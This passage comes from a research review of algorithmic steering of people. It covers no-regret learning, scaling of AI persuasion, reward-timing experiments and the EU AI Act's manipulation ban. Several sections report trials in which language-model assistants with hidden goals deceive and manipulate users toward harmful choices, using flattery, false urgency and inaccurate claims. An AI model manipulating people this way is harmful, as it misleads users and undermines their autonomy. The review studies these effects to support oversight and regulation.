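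The learner has still met the no-regret standard, because its total payoff was 0 and no single option played in every round would have given it more. But Middle would have given it a payoff of 1 in each of the 450 rounds when it played Right. A learner with no swap regret would have corrected this, so the plan fails against such a learner.

### Whether people learn in the exploitable way

Like these learners, people lean toward options that have done well. One EWA setting (δ = 1, φ = 1 and ρ = 0) is a standard mean-based rule called multiplicative weights, if the choice sensitivity suits the length of the game. But Camerer and Ho's estimates suggest that real players give missed payoffs only about half weight and gradually forget old ones.

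The optimiser's plan in the example fails if the learner forgets. If the learner always picks the option with the highest total but old payoffs fade at a realistic rate (φ = 0.9), Middle recovers seven rounds after the switch to Bottom. The optimiser then earns 2 in only six rounds, for a total of 12 points instead of 900. To repeat the plan, it would have to play Top for about 17 rounds, losing 2 in each, before the learner returned to Left.

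People can do worse than no-regret learners in other games. In rock-paper-scissors, the theorem limits the long-run gain against a no-regret learner to zero, and multiplicative weights guarantees an average loss of no more than about 26 points over 300 rounds. The students who played the five-model Markov program lost an average of 37 because their habits made them predictable, so the theorem's limits don't carry over to people. Its prediction of large gains from mean-based learners doesn't carry over either, since nobody has shown that people track their payoffs over such long periods.

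Even with more modelling power, the optimiser may also need a long time to find its best strategy. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) gives an example in which the number of rounds needed against a mean-based opponent grows exponentially with the number of actions. If the number only doubled with each action, a game with 20 actions would take about a million rounds. No person plays that long, so an algorithm would have to learn from other people's records and rely on the person resembling them. With two no-regret learners instead of one, the optimiser may also be unable to reach even the Stackelberg value, as *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) shows with a counterexample.

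The theorems fit software better than people, which matters when people let software play for them. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) analyses users who each report their private costs to a no-regret program and let the programs compete. In one example, two firms each have a cost of 1/2 per unit. If one firm tells its program the cost is 3/8, the program produces more, the rival's program produces less, and the firm's profit rises from 1/36 to 1/32. If both firms misreport until neither can gain by changing its report, each earns only 1/50. The firms can steer the programs because they can predict how the programs will react, while the programs have no way to predict the firms.

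### Persuasion as models grow

The best measurements of how steering grows come from political persuasion, where an algorithm steers by argument instead of reward. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in the UK talk with one of 19 language models, which tried to move them toward a set position on one of 707 issues. Conversations averaged nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared their final opinions with those of people who had no such conversation.

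The computing power used to train the models varied by a factor of more than 10,000. Across all the models, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 1.59 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also varied several other things, and their accepted manuscript gives the starting level for most of the gains.

| What changed | Gain in points | Persuasive effect before the gain |
|---|---|---|
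| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.59 | 10.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.50 | 8.6 |
| Picking replies with a model of persuasion, open models | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| Picking replies with a model of persuasion, commercial models | 0.63 | 9.8 |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence, instead of a basic prompt | 2.29 | 8.3 |
| Personal data about the participant | 0.43 | 8.5 |

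On this trend, a developer would need about 160 times more computing power to match the gain from the GPT-4o update, which came from changes to the later stages of training. The trend is clearest among open models that the researchers had given identical later training, which gained 1.83 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. Commercial models gained 0.32 points, which could easily have been zero, though differences in how they were trained may have hidden an effect of model size.

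The nearest equivalent to a learner model is a persuasion model that Hackenburg and colleagues trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a person's opinion would shift. During a conversation, it scored at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest score. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, making it as persuasive as the much larger GPT-4o from August 2024. So a designer with little computing power can gain a lot from data on how people in general react.

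A larger model may persuade better simply because it has more to say, even if it understands its listener no better. Models persuaded more when they made more checkable claims, and each extra claim went with a rise of about 0.3 points. Choosing replies by their predicted effect also increased the number of claims. Accuracy fell as persuasion rose. The most persuasive combination of methods had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, with 30 per cent of claims inaccurate, compared with 9.4 points and 16 per cent in the average condition.

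The experiments also measured stated opinions, and the participants were paid volunteers. A month after one of the experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained. Hackenburg and colleagues expect persuasiveness to keep rising in the near future, but they say the rise could be slowed by the cost of computing power, psychological limits on how far people can be persuaded, and people's possible reluctance to sit through long political arguments outside a survey.

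### Knowing one person

Personal data added little to persuasion. Researchers put people's initial opinions and reasons into the prompt, trained models on conversations that included details such as age and party, and gave the same details to the model that chose the replies. None of these methods increased persuasion by more than 1 point on average. Personal data may help more when an algorithm predicts repeated choices, since people's habits in rock-paper-scissors differ enough to cancel out when averaged.

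The large data sets behind models like Centaur don't follow the same person from one task to another, so the models can't learn what carries over. For *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) followed 591 people across 12 tasks and collected 261,551 valid choices. They trained a model to predict a person's choices in one task from their behaviour in another. It predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data better than Centaur did, both within a task and across tasks.

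This suggests that people's habits carry over from one game to another, so an algorithm could start a new game with some idea of how a person plays. The result is an advance in prediction, but whether it would improve steering is untested. An adaptive algorithm also learns about a person as she plays, but RaCaS's lead over the best fixed schedule doesn't measure how much that learning helps, because the two also differed in design.

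### Language models in sequential tasks

A language model that learns quickly from feedback might also learn a person's habits quickly. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five language models with 360 people, 120 on each of three tasks.

In the Iowa Gambling Task, players draw from four decks of cards over 80 rounds. Two decks pay more immediately but lose in the long run because of heavy penalties. All five models chose the better decks more often than people did. The Cambridge Gambling Task shows players the odds and asks them to bet in each round. Three models beat people, GPT-4o matched them and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, players must discover a matching rule that changes without notice. Every model beat people except DeepSeek-R1, which tied.

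The models reached these scores differently from people. Formulas fitted to the Iowa choices estimated higher learning rates and more consistent choices for the models than for people. In the Cambridge task, people raised their bets sharply as the odds improved, while the models adjusted theirs much less. After a rule change in the card-sorting task, four of the models erred mostly by continuing to follow the old rule, while people's errors were mostly scattered.

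These tasks have no opponent who reacts, so they measure skill at earning rewards, not at steering anyone. For a designer, they are more useful as a warning that an ordinary language model would be a poor substitute for people when training an adversary, because it learns too regularly. The models date from June 2024 to April 2025, and later ones may differ. A model trained further on human choices, like Centaur, is the obvious remedy, though it would have the errors that its critics describe.

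### Shown and inferred

Of the three possible sources of growth, only better models of people in general have clearly raised steering in experiments. Choosing replies by their predicted effect increased persuasion, and in the competition the schedule built on CATIE beat those built on Q-learning. In the trivia experiment by Musaffar and colleagues, the neural network did more damage than the trust formula, but the experiment had only 25 teams. Each of these comparisons changed the kind of model or added a model where there had been none, so they don't show how steering changes when the same kind of model gets ten or a hundred times more data. The shared-pool planner comes closest to showing this. Its first version only matched a simple rule, and its retrained version earned players more than that rule did, but the two versions were tested with different people in separate experiments.

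Using personal information has made persuasion slightly more effective, but any larger gain in reward tasks is inferred from better prediction. The value of planning is also inferred. Deng and colleagues proved that planning helps against certain idealised learners. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan trained adversaries to look ahead over a whole session but didn't compare them with one that looked only one trial ahead, so we don't know how much planning contributed to the 70 per cent bias.

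### An experiment to separate the three

Researchers could measure all three in one experiment on the two-option task, with the same limit of 25 rewards per option. They would train the same type of learner model on the choices of 500, 5,000 and 50,000 people. Some of the training data should come from people facing steering schedules, to reduce covariate shift. At the competition's rate of about 65 cents a person, paying the 50,000 people would cost about $33,000.

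Every new participant would first play 100 ordinary trials, then return another day to face an adversary. Half of the adversaries would receive the record of that first session. Separately, half would choose rewards to maximise the chance of a target choice on the next trial alone, and the other half would plan for the whole session. Combining these options with the three sizes of training set gives 12 versions, and the researchers would assign people to them at random. One comparison group would get randomly timed rewards, and another would face RaCaS.

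If people's responses varied as much as they did with RaCaS, about 3,400 participants across the 12 versions would give a good chance of detecting a 2-point difference between the smallest and largest training sets. A difference between the two levels of personal knowledge or planning would be easier to detect, because each level would include half of the participants instead of a third. Testing whether one factor strengthens another would take many more people.

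If the bias rose as the data grew from 500 to 5,000 people and then levelled off, that would suggest this type of model had learned what it could about the task. A steady rise would mean that companies with more data could steer people further. The researchers should repeat the experiment with the trust game, because a task with two buttons may leave a large model little to learn.

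## Do the laboratory results carry over to the AI systems people deal with?

The most successful reward schedules worked on volunteers who pressed one of two buttons for a few minutes. A company that runs a game, a news feed, a shop or an AI assistant faces different conditions, some of which make steering people harder and some easier.

### What the experiments give the algorithm

In the bandit task, the algorithm controls the rewards over a hundred identical choices, each worth only a cent. The participant can't go elsewhere without giving up the session, and she has nobody to ask because she never meets other participants.

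Commercial systems share some of these conditions.

| | Games | Feeds | Shops and pricing systems | AI assistants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of rewards | Almost complete | Partial, since other people write the posts | Prices and discounts, but not the quality of the goods | Mostly words |
| Many similar rounds | Yes | Yes | Rarely for one product | Many conversations, on different subjects |
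| Low stakes | Usually, though spending can add up | Yes, though the hours add up | Sometimes | Sometimes, but people also ask about health and savings |
| Difficulty of leaving | Players lose their progress | Users lose contact with friends | Little, if a rival sells the same thing | Little, unless the assistant holds their records |
| No outside advice | Players compare notes | Users rarely see one another's feeds | Reviews and price comparisons exist | The assistant is often the adviser |

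Games most closely resemble the laboratory experiments, because a designer can decide exactly when a player wins a prize over thousands of rounds and can test one prize schedule against another. Pricing systems resemble them least, because a customer who buys a washing machine once a decade gives the seller no sequence of choices to learn from.

Companies also have advantages that Dezfouli and colleagues lacked. They don't have to place equal rewards on every option, so they can put more rewards on the option they want people to choose. They can also retrain their models on the same users every day, which should reduce covariate shift.

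*Addictive Design as an Unfair Commercial Practice* describes two ways online platforms influence behaviour. Adaptive algorithms use a person's earlier interactions to choose what she sees next, which creates a sense of reward and reinforces the behaviour. Notifications and pop-ups use up her attention, so she acts automatically. The second resembles the lapses in the go/no-go task.

### Field experiments on feeds and prices

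The best-known field test of an adaptive feed took place around the 2020 US election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) ran it with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and reported it in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* For three months they gave some consenting users a feed that showed the newest posts first, while others kept the usual feed, ranked by an algorithm. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform.

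People who kept the ranked feed spent 73 per cent more time on Facebook than the average American user, while those switched to the chronological feed spent 37 per cent more. Ranking therefore accounted for about a fifth of the first group's time there. Switching feeds had no significant effect on political polarisation or knowledge.

This shows that an adaptive system can affect how much people use a service outside the laboratory, and that the effect can last for months. It doesn't show that reward timing was responsible, because a ranked feed may keep people on the service just by finding posts they like. The result on opinions is also limited, since the ranking algorithm was not designed to move anyone toward a political position.

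Prices have been easier to study, because a seller can assign them at random and watch who buys. In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023), Dubé and Misra ran such an experiment with the business customers of a recruitment website, then used machine learning to set a price for each customer. The best single price raised expected profit by 55 per cent over the price the company had been charging. Personal prices added another 19 per cent. Personal pricing left customers as a group worse off, although more than 60 per cent of them gained.

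This is closer to exploitation than to steering, because the seller was not trying to change what customers would choose later. The experiment is evidence that prediction carries over to real markets. A field test of steering would need to give some users of a live service rewards on a schedule based on a model of how people learn, and give other users the same number of rewards at random times.

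### A trial of assistants with hidden goals

AI assistants have little control over rewards, but they can influence people by what they say. Sabour, Liu and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial with 233 people, reported in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025). About half faced financial decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker, and the rest faced emotional ones, such as how to handle a conflict with a close friend.

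Each participant worked through three scenarios. In each, they read about a made-up user's needs and rated four options, either products or ways of coping, from 1 to 10. One option was the best for that user and the other three were harmful. The harmful products included one that might not exist, one that was over the user's budget and one with recurring fees. The harmful ways of coping were withdrawing, venting and self-blame. Participants then talked with an assistant for at least ten turns and rated the options again.

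All the assistants ran on GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, and differed only in their instructions:

- The neutral assistant had to serve the user's interests.
- The manipulative assistant had a hidden goal of promoting one harmful option. Its instructions promised 100 points for success, 50 if the user picked another harmful option and none if she picked the best one.
- The third assistant had the same hidden goal and a list of psychological tactics, such as flattery, false urgency and guilt.

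The researchers counted a harmful shift when a person's top-rated option changed to a harmful one, even if the previous one was also harmful. The table gives the share of decisions with such a shift.

| | Neutral assistant | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial, harmful shift | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial, shift toward the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
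| Emotional, harmful shift | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional, shift toward the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives 35.8 and 62.3 per cent for the first two figures in the top row, but only the figures in the table add up to 100 per cent when combined with the paper's other categories. Cohen's *h*, a standard measure of the gap between two percentages, was between 0.64 and 0.68 for the harmful shifts. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

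Participants knew they were talking to an AI, but the instructions described the study as research on personalised decision-making with AI and did not mention hidden goals. Afterwards, the researchers explained the real purpose, the best option in each scenario and why the others could do harm. Most people had found the manipulative assistants helpful. In the financial scenarios, 13 per cent of participants whose assistant had only a hidden goal mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 29 per cent of those whose assistant also had the list of tactics. In the emotional scenarios, fewer than 10 per cent noticed anything.

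The trial had no group that decided without an assistant, so part of each gap between groups reflects help from the neutral assistant. In the financial scenarios, the average rating of the best option rose from 6.2 to 7.2 after people talked with the neutral assistant and fell from 6.4 to 5.8 after they talked with the one that had only a hidden goal. The rise accounts for more than half of the difference between these two changes. The promoted option's rating is stronger evidence of manipulation, because it rose by 1.5 points with the manipulative assistant and by 0.2 with the neutral one.

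Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden goal is enough and that psychological tactics add little. But even the assistant without the list of tactics received the participant's personality traits and was instructed to consider the weaknesses that went with them.

The choices were also hypothetical, so nobody spent their own money, and the products had no brands to look up. Real buyers might check a seller with no reviews before paying, but they might also trust an assistant they had used for months more than a new one.

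### AI against professional persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments, one of which used real money. In total, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations with a human or an AI, and nobody told them which. In three of the experiments, the persuader argued for a position on a British policy question, and people rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

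The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did an average of eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did. It also beat professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm by 5.9 points.

Much of the AI's advantage came from speed. The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers slowed the AI to human speed and length, its advantage over coached debaters disappeared. The slowed AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37 at full speed.

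In the donation experiment, each person had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. The experiment compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what a donation achieves, with 18 canvassers from a single firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years.

| | Increase in average donation over a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| AI | 21.3 pence |
| Professional canvassers | 6.6 pence |

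The AI was therefore about three times as effective. This result is stronger evidence about behaviour than a change in ratings, but the sum was small and came from a bonus people had only just received. The same firm had raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36 each, in its earlier work for the charity. The canvassers also had to type, so they could not use their voices or faces.

The effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, typically ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 about four and a half months after the experiment, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what they gave.

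### How persuasion differs from reward timing

Persuasion and reward timing can push a person toward the same choice in different ways. Suppose a shop wants a customer to switch to its own coffee. It could time its discounts so that she often finds one when she tries that coffee and seldom finds one on her usual brand, and she would draw her own conclusions over many visits. Or its assistant could tell her that the shop's coffee is better, which could change her mind in one conversation without changing any price.

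Steering someone by timing rewards requires a sequence of similar choices, control over what each one brings, and a way to predict what the person will do next. Steering someone by persuasion requires a few minutes of their attention and a supply of claims, but hardly any personal data.

The defences differ as well. A customer can look up a claim about coffee or ask a friend, but she can't look up a discount she never saw. In practice, people may not check claims either. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and people's sense that the persuader had made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

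Success with one method is therefore weak evidence for the other. The donation result doesn't show that a reward schedule would hold a user who can leave, and the 70 per cent bias in the bandit task doesn't show that people will follow written advice. Even the effects of persuasion on attitudes and on behaviour may be unrelated, according to earlier research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues.

An assistant could also combine the two, timing its praise or offers as well as making arguments, because a person who uses it every day gives it many rounds. None of these experiments tested that combination.

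### Warnings and doubts

The people who built the steering algorithms have warned about misuse. When CSIRO announced the 2020 results, Dezfouli called for proper governance and said the research would help detect patterns that others could misuse. Sabour and colleagues want rules that protect users' autonomy, and argue that people distrust advertisers but see an assistant's advice as unbiased. Hackenburg and colleagues worry about who controls the most persuasive systems. Rich campaigns might buy better persuasion than their rivals. Even if everyone has access, the companies that build the models could decide which positions the models will argue for.

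Hackenburg and colleagues also give most of the reasons to expect smaller effects outside the laboratory. Their participants were paid to talk about policy questions and did so for a median of 14 minutes. Few people would talk that long with a campaign's chatbot. A persuader has to reach people first, and platforms control access to them. How often people encounter a message may matter more than how persuasive it is. People trust friends and doctors more than strangers, and the human persuaders in the experiments were all strangers.

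Results from Google DeepMind support caution about generalising. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Some people talked with the company's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal, and others read one-sided information cards. The model often moved beliefs more than the cards did. But the finance studies, where people believed they were investing a bonus, were the only ones in which it made them significantly more likely to commit money. In the health studies, the version with a covert goal but no instruction to manipulate strengthened people's existing preferences less than the cards did. Results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

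The present evidence doesn't settle the question for either side. An effect that shrinks to 1.9 points after ten months is small for one person, but participants had usually talked about an issue only once. Many people talk with assistants every week, and nobody has measured whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or whether people become harder to move. The evidence gap is wider for reward timing, because the experiments measured choices only while the reward schedule was running.

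### The European Union's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act contains the most direct legal limit on steering. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour. *Addictive Design and Digital Platforms*, a report by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), explains that the ban applies only if the system impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and can cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

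A company can break the rule without meaning to, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* confirms. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* quotes wording that covers systems with either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour. This matters because a program trained to maximise the time or money people spend could learn a manipulative schedule that no designer had planned.

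The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the European Commission published guidelines on it two days later. The guidelines aren't binding (Carette 2026, *Boundaries Of AI*). One of their examples, which is close to the bandit experiments, is a game that uses AI to monitor children and give them personalised rewards through addictive reinforcement loops. Such a game would exploit children's vulnerability, and the harm could include addiction and poor results at school.

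The requirement of significant harm leaves much steering outside the ban. The volunteers in the bandit task lost almost nothing, so the same schedule in a commercial app for adults would probably be legal. An assistant that led people to a weight-loss drug that didn't exist, as one of Sabour's scenarios allowed, would be a much clearer case for the ban. AEPD reads the bans broadly, as covering AI used for addictive design that is automated, personalised and in real time. A court might not go that far where the harm is small.

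Breaches can cost a company up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its annual worldwide turnover, according to Pingen (2025). According to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, the Commission's AI Office enforces the bans for systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines, and for systems from companies that also supply the underlying general-purpose model. National authorities handle most of the rest. There don't seem to be any published decisions under the manipulation ban yet, so companies have only the guidelines' examples to go by.

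Chatbots have also had to tell people that they are automated since 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). This helps against impersonation but probably does little against steering, because knowing that a chatbot is automated does not reveal whether it has a hidden goal. Sabour's participants knew they were talking to an AI, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive.

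Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* describes EU guidelines on protecting minors that deal directly with reward design. They advise platforms to turn off "streaks", autoplay and push notifications by default, and to have recommender systems give priority to what children say they want over what their behaviour suggests. The change to recommender systems would remove much of the data a learner model uses.

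### What AI developers promise

The AI Act also requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to address harmful manipulation as one of several large-scale risks. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), the code's signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

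OpenAI and Google DeepMind treat persuasion and manipulation differently in their safety policies. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework and said it would address it in other ways, such as limits on using its products for political campaigning. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out the capabilities that would require stronger safeguards.

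In its tests, Google DeepMind distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion, which gives people reasons and evidence they can examine. Akbulut and colleagues looked for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt and false urgency. The cues appeared in 30.3 per cent of Gemini 3 Pro's replies on public policy when it was instructed to use them, and in 8.8 per cent when it was given only a covert goal. How often the model used the cues did not reliably predict how much it influenced people, so a company can't judge the danger just by counting cues in transcripts.

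These tests cover what a model says in conversation. They would miss a game or feed that steers people by timing rewards, which doesn't require a language model.
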